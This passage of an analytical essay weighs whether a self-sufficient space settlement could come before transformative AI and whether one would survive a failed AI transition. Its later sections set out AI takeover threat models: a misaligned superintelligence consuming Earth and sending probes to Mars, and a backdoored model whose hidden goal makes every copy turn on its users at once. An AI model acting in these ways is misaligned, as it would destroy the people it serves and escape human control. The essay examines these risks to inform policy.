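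The 1,000 residents need an average of 11.8 megawatts to live and farm, and 19.5 megawatts if they also manufacture all their new equipment. NASA has asked industry for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, which the US government wants to develop by 2030. With manufacturing, the settlement would need nearly 200 times that minimum.

### Growth from a thousand to a million

Once a small settlement works, it still has to grow. If its capacity to support people rises at a steady rate *g*, the time it takes to go from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

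time = ln(*C*₁/*C*₀)/*g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turyshev applies the formula to a tenfold expansion, which takes 46 years at 5 per cent a year and 23 years at 10 per cent. Growing from 1,000 people to a million is a thousandfold expansion. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, that takes 138 years at 5 per cent and 69 years at 10 per cent.

The rate *g* is the growth that remains after replacing worn-out equipment. If equipment wears out at 5 per cent a year, a settlement growing at 10 per cent has to add 15 per cent to its stock every year. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades, while importing machinery and selling abroad. A young settlement could grow faster for a while, because Earth could pay for its expansion, as European states once did for their colonies. But to reach a million people in 30 years, it would have to average 23 per cent a year over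 the whole period.

Nobody has shown that self-sufficiency requires a million people. Avoiding inbreeding would take far fewer. Turyshev calculates that about 390 people who all contribute equally to the next generation would keep inbreeding below 5 per cent over 40 generations, and about 1,990 would keep it below 1 per cent. Real families differ in size and some people have no children, so the actual population would have to be larger, but thousands might be enough.

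Industry probably sets the higher figure, because someone must have the knowledge and time to make each essential thing. Donofrio and Kirk (2021), in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*, say self-sufficiency would take hundreds of thousands of people and come at least 25 to 50 years after the first settlers arrive. This is weak evidence, because they do not derive either number and their plan assumes cheap freight and fertiliser already found on Mars. If 10,000 people were enough, the growth stage would last only 23 to 46 years. The minimum size of a complete industrial society therefore affects the date as much as the growth rate does, and it is just as uncertain.

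### The last imports

The heaviest things are the easiest to make locally. Shielding the living areas of 1,000 people on Mars from radiation takes about 157,000 tonnes of soil and rock, five times the mass of all their equipment. Robots only have to dig it up and pile it on the roof. A settlement could therefore obtain more than four-fifths of its mass locally within a few years and still be far from independent, because computer chips, seals, catalysts and medicines weigh very little but each need their own industry.

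Turyshev uses the example of a pilot factory that makes 100 tonnes a year of one kind of product to show how imports persist. Over ten years, including three spent working up to full output, the factory cuts total deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. At full output, the settlement no longer imports the finished product, but it still imports 16 tonnes a year of ingredients and parts, without which the factory would stop.

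For a whole economy, he uses a standard model in which making one good uses up others. In a simplified version with a single good, if making a tonne of machinery wears out 0.3 tonnes of machinery, the settlement has to produce about 1.43 tonnes for every tonne it gains. If making a tonne wears out a full tonne, the settlement gains nothing, however much it produces. A real settlement has to produce more than it uses up of thousands of linked goods at the same time, with enough power and labour for all of them. Showing this on paper would not be enough, because the calculation assumes that every process exists and works in local conditions.

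Chips illustrate how long these supply chains become. One of the machines that print the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts, and most of the firms that make those parts need suppliers of their own. Settlers could use much cruder chips, as engineers did in the 1970s. They could also bring a large stock, since chips are light. Turyshev considers long-lasting imported components a sensible intermediate step, but he would not call a settlement that relies on them self-sustaining. He would instead state how many years it can last.

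Medicines are harder to stockpile. The space station carries 106 of them, and Turyshev cites a study that found shelf-life records for 91. For 54 of those, even the longest labelled shelf life was three years or less. A Martian settlement that missed one delivery would go 52 months between shipments, longer than any of those shelf lives, although medicines do not become useless on their expiry date. The station's portable blood analyser uses refrigerated cartridges that last six months. It also needs regular software updates and an access code, so a settlement that lost contact with Earth could lose its blood tests even if it still had plenty of cartridges.

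SpaceX's switch to the Moon may make this last stage harder. Mars has carbon dioxide and some nitrogen in its thin air, and Turyshev calculates that a modest air intake could replace the nitrogen that leaks from a base of 1,000 people. The Moon has no such atmosphere. Instruments have detected nitrogen compounds in material from its polar soil, but nobody knows whether there is enough to mine. A lunar base would be easier to start than one on Mars because help is days away, but it would probably be harder to make independent.

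### Children who can have children

A settlement cut off from Earth would die out within a lifetime if its people couldn't have children, however much it could manufacture. Turyshev found no data on any human pregnancy, birth or childhood in space, and the animal evidence covers only parts of the life cycle. On the space station, mouse embryos have developed through their first few days. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced offspring, but the eggs were fertilised on Earth. In another experiment, female mice spent 42 days in orbit and became pregnant soon after they returned. Their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups, and their granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve. The cause might be radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing, but the experiment can't show which.

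We can infer little from such partial results about the effects of gravity on Mars, which is 38 per cent as strong as Earth's. In one flight experiment, mice at 67 per cent of Earth's gravity kept their normal muscle function, while mice at 33 per cent were only partly protected. Martian gravity is between the two levels, close to the lower one. Lunar gravity, at about 17 per cent, looks worse. After less than four weeks at that level, mice had nearly a third less bone volume, by one measure, than those kept on the ground.

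Artificial gravity might solve the problem. On Mars, a centrifuge with a radius of about 207 metres, turning twice a minute, would give its occupants their full Earth weight. But its bearings and seals would wear out, and a settlement living without Earth would need the industry to keep making new ones.

Radiation is easier to control but limits how people could live. Turyshev chose ten millisieverts a year from cosmic rays as a design target, not as a known safe dose. Residents living under about three metres of dense rock could spend about 272 hours a year outside before exceeding it. Nobody has established a safe lifetime limit for people who grow up with such exposure.

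These questions take a long time to answer because people take a long time to grow up. Extra money can pay for more experiments at the same time, but it can't make a generation shorter. Experiments on animals come first, and Turyshev thinks a serious programme could take 10 to 20 years. If the first child is born off Earth in 2045, that child might become a parent around 2070, and their children would be old enough to have children of their own in the 2090s.

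Small populations also produce evidence slowly. If 300 babies were born without a particular complication, doctors could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was below about 1 per cent. A stable settlement of 1,000 has about 13 births a year, so reaching 300 would take about 23 years. Complications that affect one birth in a thousand could go unnoticed for generations.

### Able to survive, and known to be able

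A settlement might be able to survive alone long before anyone could prove it. Turyshev asks what it would take to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a habitat has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century without a catastrophic failure. Engineers relying only on operating experience would need about 30,000 years of it without such a failure, added up across habitats of the same kind, so ten successful years would be little evidence. In practice, they would combine tests of individual parts with models of how failures spread, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

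A settlement meant as a hedge doesn't need to be nearly so reliable. But by the same formula, proving even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a century would take about 430 settlement-years without a failure, or 43 years of operation for ten independent settlements.

A settlement protects the species if it would in fact survive without Earth. Its people might be able to bear healthy children in Martian gravity without trouble. If they lost contact with Earth, they would also work much harder at making their own chips than they did while imports were cheap, and a 30-year stock would give them 30 years to learn. On this view, a settlement could become an effective refuge while engineers still classed it as dependent on Earth.

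A settlement might also seem more independent than it is, because it relies on some catalyst or calibration standard that nobody thought to list. The only complete test is to stop all deliveries for longer than the stores last, but few governments or companies would risk thousands of lives to run it. Turyshev proposes gradually longer interruptions, each followed by a check that the settlers have rebuilt their reserves. He would also count advice and software checks from Earth as imports, because a settlement that asks Earth how to repair its reactor still depends on Earth.

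He thinks that, with steady investment, habitats that can recover from failures, pilot plants for local resources, and experiments with controlled gravity are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years. An industry that can renew itself broadly would take several more decades. He says the completion of an independent, self-renewing population "cannot yet be dated". These are one engineer's judgements, not statistical forecasts, but his refusal to give a date follows from his rule that nobody can calculate the length of the longest chain of tasks without knowing how long each task will take.

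### Sceptics, advocates and the dates they imply

The best-known recent case against early settlement is *A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. They argue that space cannot save humanity from a near-term calamity, and they think the present age is "simply not golden enough" to produce an independent economy on Mars. They would wait for better technology and knowledge before attempting a settlement.

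*Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (Skran, 2024) appeared in the journal of the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement. Skran calls the near-term refuge a straw man because he knows of nobody except Musk who seriously proposes one, and he doubts that Musk believes his own numbers. He says that people may not start building a truly independent settlement for a hundred years. He wants a profitable economy in low Earth orbit within ten years and one that reaches the Moon in the fifty years after that. Settlements that still depended on Earth would follow, and a self-sustaining civilisation across the inner solar system would come hundreds of years later. He writes that humanity's chances of survival would not materially improve until that last stage.

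The two sides disagree much less about the date than about when to start. Skran imagines that humanity can settle space only for a limited period of unknown length. If the period is very short, everyone dies whatever they do. If it is very long, even a slow effort succeeds. Hurrying makes a difference only if the period is just long enough for a fast effort, and since nobody can rule that out, he would hurry. He adds that technology doesn't develop by itself, and that launch costs hardly fell for decades until SpaceX set out to lower them.

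The history of launch costs supports him on rockets. But the same kind of push might not bring independence much closer, because rockets are probably not on the longest chain. An advocate who accepted Turyshev's rule would spend more on raising several generations of mice in an orbiting centrifuge and on finding out how small a chip or drug factory can be. That research would also help people who want to wait identify what they are waiting for.

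The table puts the estimates in calendar dates to make them easier to compare. It assumes that the first Starship leaves for Mars at the end of 2028, that settlers found a permanent base in 2040, and that a base for 1,000 people is fully equipped by 2050. All three dates are early. The 2050 date would require pilot plants to work by about 2036 and the 13-year build-up to start immediately afterward.

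| Basis of the estimate | Time needed | Self-sufficient in about |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2024 goal | 20 years from the first ship | 2048 |
| Donofrio and Kirk | At least 25 to 50 years from founding | 2065 to 2090 |
| Musk's 2017 article | 40 to 100 years from the first ship | 2068 to 2128 |
| Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people | 23 to 46 years | 2073 to 2096 |
| Growth from 1,000 to a million people | 69 to 138 years | 2119 to 2188 |
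| Skran | Construction may not start for 100 years | After 2124 |

Only Musk's 2024 goal falls before 2060, and he has the poorest record of the forecasters on Mars. His more careful 2017 estimate of 40 to 100 years puts the early end in the late 2060s. The rows for growth leave out failed designs, lost funding and problems with pregnancy, and they count a settlement as self-sufficient as soon as it is large enough. Setting aside Musk's goal, the earliest plausible date with ordinary engineering is about the 2070s, and the twenty-second century is more likely.

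## How likely settlement is to come first

Most of the forecasts point to transformative AI before about 2040, while ordinary engineering is unlikely to produce a self-sufficient settlement before the 2070s. A settlement could still come first, because AI might be very late or the builders unusually quick. To work out how likely that is, take each year in which the AI transition might come, multiply its probability by the chance that a settlement is already self-sufficient, and add up the results. In symbols,

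P(settlement first) = Σ *a*(*t*) × *r*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is the probability that the transition comes in year *t*, and the *readiness* *r*(*t*) is the chance that a settlement is self-sufficient when that year begins. For AI, the total is an estimate of *s*, the term for timing in the insurance formula *p*(1 − *sd*).

### A worked example

The inputs in this table are assumptions rather than a forecaster's estimates, but they are roughly consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the engineering studies.

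| AI transition comes | Probability | Readiness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 2035 to 2055 | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 2055 to 2085 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| After 2085 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.25% |

Compared with those sources, the inputs favour settlement. The 15 per cent chance that AI arrives after 2055 is near the top of the range that the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, although some experts would put it much higher. An average readiness of 10 per cent between 2055 and 2085 is high if the 2070s are the earliest plausible date for settlement.

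The total probability that settlement comes first is about 3 per cent, and all but a quarter of a percentage point of that comes from the 15 per cent of cases in which AI arrives after 2055. Whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2034 therefore makes no difference. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the first period to the second raises the total by a tenth of a point, but moving them to the last period more than doubles it, to about 7 per cent.

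### Earlier AI, later AI and faster builders

Lifland and colleagues forecast in November that AI may well match top experts before 2028, which is a reason to put more probability in the first period. If the four probabilities are 85, 12, 2 and 1 per cent, the chance that settlement comes first falls to 0.7 per cent.

A panel of AI experts expects slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms at least nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a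 75 per cent chance by 2065. These forecasts give probabilities of roughly 14, 33, 25 and 28 per cent for the four periods, which imply about a 14 per cent chance that settlement comes first. More than half of that chance comes from cases where most of the panel does not agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

The panel's dates deserve less weight than more recent forecasts. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's evidence of acceleration, and one of their short-term predictions soon looked too low. They expected the best AI to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR reported a model at just over three hours. This fits the pattern of underestimation that Todd found.

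The estimates of readiness are just as open to dispute. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40 per cent chance of yes to the question *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018). This matches the readiness in the last row of the worked example, but it is probably too high for this purpose, because forecasters who expect advanced AI this century will have counted settlements that AI helps to build after the transition. If readiness is zero until 2055, 1 per cent from 2055 to 2085 and 20 per cent afterwards, the total chance that settlement comes first is about 1 per cent.

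Musk's supporters would choose much higher numbers. His 2024 goal implies a self-sustaining city in about 2048, which is the most optimistic date. Even if he were certain to meet it, settlement would come first only if AI arrived after 2048. In the worked example, that happens about 24 per cent of the time, assuming that arrivals between 2035 and 2055 are evenly spread.

| Inputs | Chance that settlement comes first |
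|---|---|
| Worked example | 3% |
| Earlier AI | 0.7% |
| AI on the expert panel's dates | 14% |
| Slower settlement | 1% |
| Readiness doubled in every period | 6.5% |
| Settlement certain to be ready in 2048 | 24% |

The evidence best supports a 1 to 5 per cent chance that a self-sufficient space settlement will come before transformative AI. A much higher estimate requires assuming either the panel's dates for AI or a date for the city close to Musk's.

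### A refuge under construction

Turyshev has a formula for how much protection a refuge gives when a catastrophe might strike before its builders finish. Over a period of *T* years, the Turyshev formula gives the reduction in the risk of extinction as

Δ*p* = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) is the rate at which the risk of losing everyone on Earth accumulates at time *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the chance that people beyond Earth would carry on after a loss at that time. The integral works like the sum for AI dates, with two changes. It counts catastrophes instead of arrivals of AI, and *q* includes survival as well as readiness, so a finished settlement that dies along with Earth adds nothing.

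In his example, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over a century, spread evenly. A settlement cannot survive without Earth for the first 30 years, but after that it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving whatever happens to Earth. A settlement that was self-sufficient immediately would cut the risk by 0.90 percentage points. Because the settlement offers no protection during the first 30 years, the actual reduction is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63 percentage points.

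Spreading the risk evenly over the century makes sense for asteroids, which are as likely to arrive in one decade as in any other, but the danger from AI is probably greatest during the transition itself. Suppose the century's risk still totals 1 per cent, but the remaining risk halves every ten years. An eighth is then left after 30 years, and the settlement cuts the risk by about 0.11 percentage points. If the remaining risk halves every five years, one sixty-fourth is left after 30 years and the reduction is 0.014 percentage points, less than a fortieth of the figure in Turyshev's example.

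If the total risk is 10 per cent, all these reductions would be ten times larger, but the settlement would still remove only about 11 per cent of the risk in the ten-year case and 1.4 per cent in the five-year case. Both figures assume the settlement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, which may be far too high against a misaligned superintelligence.

An early discussion on the forum LessWrong contained the core of this argument. One commenter wrote that by the time anyone finished a self-sustaining colony, only a small fraction of the risk from causes other than misaligned AI would remain. The commenter recommended working on safe AI and on shelters on Earth instead. Another replied that this depended on the probability distributions for the colony's completion date and for the timing of the risk, and asked to see both. The first commenter's point also applies to risk from AI if transformative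 AI arrives within a few decades.

### Why the two dates are linked

For simplicity, the readiness estimates in the worked example don't account for why AI is late. Strictly, *r*(*t*) should be the readiness in futures where AI arrives in year *t*. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2085, something has delayed it, and the same thing may have delayed the settlement.

A major war could destroy chip factories and launch sites, or divert money from both AI and space settlement. Technology might advance more slowly than it has, leaving robots clumsy and computers little better than today's. Regulation could delay AI alone or both projects. A limit on large AI training runs would not necessarily affect rockets, but a government that restricted AI out of a wider distrust of new technology might also refuse to let anyone launch a nuclear reactor.

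War or general stagnation could delay settlement as well as AI, which would lower readiness in some of the late-arrival cases that matter most to the calculation. Suppose that they explain half the cases in which AI arrives after 2055, and that readiness in those cases is 2 per cent between 2055 and 2085 and 10 per cent later, instead of 10 and 40 per cent. Average readiness then falls to 6 per cent in the earlier period and 25 per cent in the later one, and the chance that settlement comes first drops from 3.25 to 2.1 per cent.

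Some causes of delay would affect only AI. A shortage of training data would not slow rocket production, and investors disappointed in AI might move their money elsewhere. The effect on settlement is hard to predict because SpaceX is both the leading settlement company and a large builder of AI infrastructure. According to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026), AI took 86 per cent of the company's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. That AI spending was more than four times what its space division spent on capital projects in all of 2025. *From rockets to data centers* (Yu, 2026) describes AI as SpaceX's largest investment priority and a growing source of revenue from cloud computing. If AI stalled, the company might spend more on rockets, or it might have much less money to spend overall.

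If SpaceX pays for its settlement with profits from AI, its spending may also hasten transformative AI, which the settlement has to precede. Turyshev's formula can allow for this, but only if *f* describes the risk with the settlement programme under way, including any danger that the programme adds.

### Why a warning would come too late

If governments wait for clear signs of danger from AI before building a settlement, as they might prefer to, they will need enough warning to finish it. Turyshev argues that, for threats in general, a few years' warning doesn't help a project that takes decades unless a settlement can already support itself.

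Recent signs in AI have given much less time than that. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026 came five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. If they are also right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, that warning will have come about a year before the milestone, less than the 26 months between launch opportunities to Mars.

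A longer warning wouldn't help much either, since even fifteen years is shorter than Musk's twenty-year goal. If a settlement takes 45 years to become self-sufficient, its builders would have had to start in 1990 to finish by 2035. Gottlieb's advice to prepare before the threat appears is sound, but for AI, the time to start may have passed before most people had heard of the danger.

Late warnings would help a settlement that was almost independent, because its people could stockpile computer chips and medicines and recruit the specialists they lacked. On present evidence, though, no settlement will be that close to independence for decades.

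A short warning is more useful when the response is quick. A spacecraft can push an asteroid off course if astronomers find it early enough. In its DART test, NASA hit a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and changed its orbital period by about 33 minutes. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow development together while governments negotiate an international agreement. A pause would be hard to arrange, but it could begin within months.

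### How far money moves the date

An advocate can accept these numbers and still want to build a settlement, because even a 3 per cent chance of having a refuge in time seems worth a great deal if humanity's whole future is at stake.

But a new programme would add only part of the 3 per cent chance, because SpaceX is already trying to build a city on Mars and Musk has an enormous incentive to succeed. Fortune (2026) reports that his shares tied to the city could be worth $600 billion or more, though the company must also reach a value of $7.5 trillion. The award depends on the number of residents, so it offers nothing extra for making them independent of Earth. The value of additional spending depends on how much sooner it would make a settlement ready.

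If extra money brings readiness forward by *k* years, the chance that settlement comes first rises by the probability that AI arrives during those *k* years. In the worked example, AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving between 2055 and 2085, or about a third of a percentage point each year, so moving readiness from 2080 to 2075 would add about 1.7 points. With the earlier AI dates, the same change would add only 0.3 points. The reduction in extinction risk is this gain multiplied by the chance that AI kills everyone on Earth and the chance that the settlement survives it.

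Money might save the most time once a settlement has started to grow. If Earth paid for imports, a settlement of a thousand people could grow at 10 per cent a year instead of 5, and would then reach a million in about 2119 instead of 2188. Those 69 years would change which comes first only if transformative AI arrives between the two dates. In the worked example, the chance that it arrives after 2085 is just 5 per cent. Speeding up the early stages would help much more, because AI is more likely to arrive in the years gained, but those stages are also the hardest to speed up.

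In *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033*, a study for NASA, Linck, Crane and colleagues (2019) examined whether astronauts could set off by 2033 to orbit Mars without landing. They concluded that a 2033 departure was infeasible under NASA's plans at the time, "even without budget constraints", and that the earliest feasible departure was 2037. They compared a flat human spaceflight budget totalling $193 billion over 19 years with a growing one totalling $234 billion. The extra $41 billion made a delay to 2039 less likely and might have allowed a departure in 2035, but with a high risk of delay and less time to reduce the dangers to the crew's health.

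Some steps took a fixed amount of time, such as a year-long test flight of the ship that would carry the crew. The study assumed NASA's own rocket and a new station orbiting the Moon, so a company with a different design might move faster. But even though the mission needed no factories, farms or children on Mars, raising its funding by more than a fifth brought it forward by about two years at most. If transformative AI arrives before 2035, no amount of money would produce a self-sufficient settlement first.

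The same money could also do something else. Turyshev compares a settlement with an alternative, such as prevention or shelters on Earth. Leaving aside other benefits such as science, the settlement is the better choice only if

*Vp*(*q* − *e*) > extra cost

where *V* is the value of avoiding extinction, *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *q* is the share of that risk the settlement removes and *e* is the share the alternative removes. In one of his examples, *q* is 0.9, *e* is 0.5 and the extra cost is a thousandth of *V*. The settlement then wins if the catastrophe has more than a 0.25 per cent chance of happening. For AI, the worked example makes *q* about 0.03 at most, even if distance gives perfect protection. Any alternative that costs no more and removes over 3 per cent of the risk from AI would be better.

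*An informal review of space exploration*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends working directly on human-made dangers in general. It suggests that people could "forget about space for 200 years" because cosmic disasters are rare and later technology would make settlement much easier. An article in Scientific American also argues that a Martian settlement is unlikely to become self-sufficient soon, and warns that "we may not have the time to wait". It describes food security, asteroid deflection, pandemic preparedness and peace as far better value.

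Shelters on Earth are the closest substitute for a settlement. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, started on opposite sides of the question and agreed that shelters should come first. They estimated that a building for 4,000 families, or 16,000 people, would cost about $1 billion, excluding power and food production. They estimated that taking the same number of people and their equipment to Mars would cost between $1.6 billion and $160 billion. They scaled the Mars range down from Musk's estimate for a city of a million, which understates the cost because a small settlement still needs nearly as many kinds of factory as a large one.

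They made an exception for rogue AI, which they thought a distant colony might survive when a shelter on Earth would not. They also saw one political advantage to a space colony. A government that loses interest can close a shelter and send everyone home, but bringing thousands of colonists back from Mars would cost billions of dollars, so it might have to keep supporting them.

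## What a settlement would survive if the AI transition went wrong

Distance gives a city on Mars an advantage that no shelter on Earth can match. If the city is already self-sufficient when the AI transition goes badly, whether it preserves the species depends on *d*, its chance of escaping the same danger. That chance varies enormously with the kind of failure.

Musk heard the main objection in 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited his rocket factory. Musk said that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. According to *The control key* (2023), Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. In the New York Times' version, retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had apparently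 not thought of this, and soon afterwards invested heavily in DeepMind.

### A superintelligence that wants resources

A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone without hating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the most likely outcome of rushing to build one is that it consumes Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal. They make this forecast in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that, as its industry grew, the AI might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the whole planet apart.

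An AI with such plans has no obvious reason to stop at Earth. Mars also has metals and sunlight, and the settlement's reactors and factories would be among the most useful things there.

Thorstad uses this kind of case to argue against the idea that settling space would soon make humanity safe. He grants that settlements would help with natural disasters and perhaps with climate change, but Ord puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at only one in a thousand. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that a machine that had come to control all life on Earth would be stymied by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". His doubt is reasonable, because the machine would already have overcome armies, governments and eight billion people, and a small city in sealed buildings could offer much less resistance. Thorstad allows that people spread across many star systems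 might get years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

Ord makes a similar point with statistics in *The Precipice*. If each of three worlds has a 10 per cent chance of destruction and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If every disaster that strikes one world also strikes the others, the chance of losing them all stays at 10 per cent however many worlds people settle. Ord thinks the risks from disease, war and tyranny are partly correlated across planets, and the risk from misaligned AI almost completely. Partial correlation still leaves some protection. If nine out of ten disasters that killed everyone on Earth also killed everyone on Mars, *d* would be 0.1.

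The astronomer Michael Garrett is more hopeful. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that superintelligence destroys most technical civilisations within about 200 years, before they can settle other planets, which would explain why astronomers have found none. He recommends regulating AI and also spreading to other planets, because he thinks the threat eases once people and AI no longer share a limited space. That would be true if the AI stayed behind, but an AI capable of destroying a civilisation could presumably follow the settlers to another planet.

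### Settlements that cut off contact

The political scientist Matthew Rendall accepts that many settlements, perhaps most, would be vulnerable, but doubts that all would be. A misaligned AI that travels as a radio signal needs someone to receive it, as does a computer virus or the design for a disease. Some people would settle other worlds to get away from Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might go to preserve humanity. Rendall expects many such groups to isolate themselves. He admits that their controls would not block everything. Twentieth-century dictatorships never managed to shut out foreign broadcasts completely, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into listening. But if there were enough settlements, only a few would have to succeed in isolating themselves.

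This argument depends heavily on the number of settlements. Suppose each has an independent 20 per cent chance of staying isolated and surviving. With ten settlements, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single settlement. A first city on Mars would be the only settlement for a long time, so it would get little of the benefit Rendall describes.

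A physical probe, however, needs no receiver. A commenter who replied to Rendall pointed out that an automated killer probe is far easier to send a long way than a human colony, so an AI trying to hunt down the colonies could find them. Distances within the solar system are also short for a machine that can wait years. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and Mars in less than nine months even by the slow route. A Martian city would be hard to hide, because Earth would know where it was and a base of a thousand people using 20 megawatts would be a warm spot on a cold planet.

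A colony would also be easy to destroy. According to Nautilus, a large enough hole in the dome of a sealed colony would kill thousands. A power failure could also leave colonists without breathable air, whereas people on Earth can breathe without power.

Rendall thinks distance may favour the defenders, because an attacker has to send its forces a very long way and the settlers might see a probe coming. This is a fair point if the two worlds are similar in strength, but an AI that held Earth would have Earth's factories, while the settlers might still be struggling to make their own computer chips. The AI could send a thousand probes, and more if those failed.

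He also imagines communities that survive because they give up modern technology or because some disaster returns them to Neolithic conditions. People could live that way on a planet with breathable air, but not on Mars, where they would suffocate.

### Whether an AI would bother

Rendall's better argument is that an AI would need strange motives to wipe out a hermit settlement that never troubled it.

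His critic answered by asking why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people who live on an island in the Indian Ocean. An AI that killed them because it wanted all available matter for computers would want the matter in a distant colony as well. If the AI had no reason to kill harmless, isolated people, it would probably spare the islanders too, and humanity would survive on Earth without a settlement. A settlement would therefore prevent extinction only if the AI killed everyone on Earth, including the most isolated people, and then left the settlers alone.

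Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion, which would probably reach Mars, and about 4 from AIs that want to kill people, which would probably go to Mars to do so. Roughly another 4 come from the takeover itself, because killing people might make it easier for an AI to gain or keep power. Distance from Earth would be of much help only in this last group of cases, which accounts for about a sixth of the extinction risk.

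Even then, the settlement might not last. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* observes that once people have lost control, an AI would not need to act quickly, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. An AI that ignored a settlement during the takeover could still destroy it a century later if it got in the way.

An AI might instead spare people because it cared about them slightly. Greenblatt calculates that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that the AI will have some small motive of this kind and that it will be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. This would protect people on Earth too, which makes a settlement less necessary. But settlers already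 live in shelters, so the AI could spare them by leaving them alone, whereas if it boiled the oceans it would have to build shelters for the survivors on Earth.

A reader of Redwood Research's post put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* argues that even an AI that cared slightly would spare humans only if it were willing to give something up for them. Such an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet still choose an extra galaxy over keeping them.

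Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. On this view, an AI that had killed everyone on Earth would have done so on purpose and would have the same reason to kill the settlers, because they could build spacecraft and perhaps a rival AI, unlike an isolated tribe such as the Sentinelese.

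Levin also suspects that a rogue AI might be irrational enough to attack humanity even if doing so seriously harmed or endangered the AI itself. This may be the strongest argument for settling far from Earth. An AI that killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen, then broke down because nobody maintained its power stations, would never reach Mars. This scenario requires an AI that can kill eight billion people but can't run an economy without them.

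*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why astronomers see no alien civilisations, agrees with Popov that AI would drop the human desire for prestige that drives much of space exploration, but not that every AI would stop expanding. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge, reduce risks to itself or keep its options open would still have reason to send out quiet probes. That makes a visit to the settlement likely, though not necessarily a hostile one.

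### The AI inside the settlement

A settlement would probably depend on AI from the day it opened, though the arguments about signals and probes assume that AI would have to reach it from Earth. Labour would be the settlement's scarcest resource, and residents would need expert help with thousands of jobs, from surgery to reactor repair. A small city is unlikely to develop its own frontier AI, so it would use systems from the same few companies that supply Earth.

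AI systems on Earth and Mars could fail for the same reason if they were copies of one model. If training gave that model a hidden goal, every copy would have it, including the one running the air supply on Mars, and cutting radio contact with Earth would not remove it. The settlers might get no warning, since copies that behaved well until some condition was met could turn against their users on both planets at about the same time.

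New versions would also be easy to send. In *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, Kinsman estimates that a superintelligent model could probably be compressed to a few terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, five terabytes would reach Mars in under five days. Settlers would have strong reasons to accept each update, because the newer model would be better at medicine and engineering.

A settlement could protect itself by refusing updates and keeping an older model that people understood well. It could also buy systems from several developers, or control air and power with simple software that no AI can change. These measures would reduce the risk it shares with Earth, but they would also lower productivity, and a young settlement would have little to spare. The settlement would also have to adopt them before anyone knew that Earth's systems were dangerous.

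Rendall suggests that some settlements could use their own superintelligence to keep out hostile superintelligences. That would work only if the settlers could trust it. If people knew how to build one that reliably protected them, they could also use it on Earth, and there would be much less danger to escape from. A settlement could still be useful if a reckless developer on Earth ignored that knowledge while the settlers applied it, but the settlers would then have to win against an opponent with a much larger industrial base.

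### Pandemics and wars

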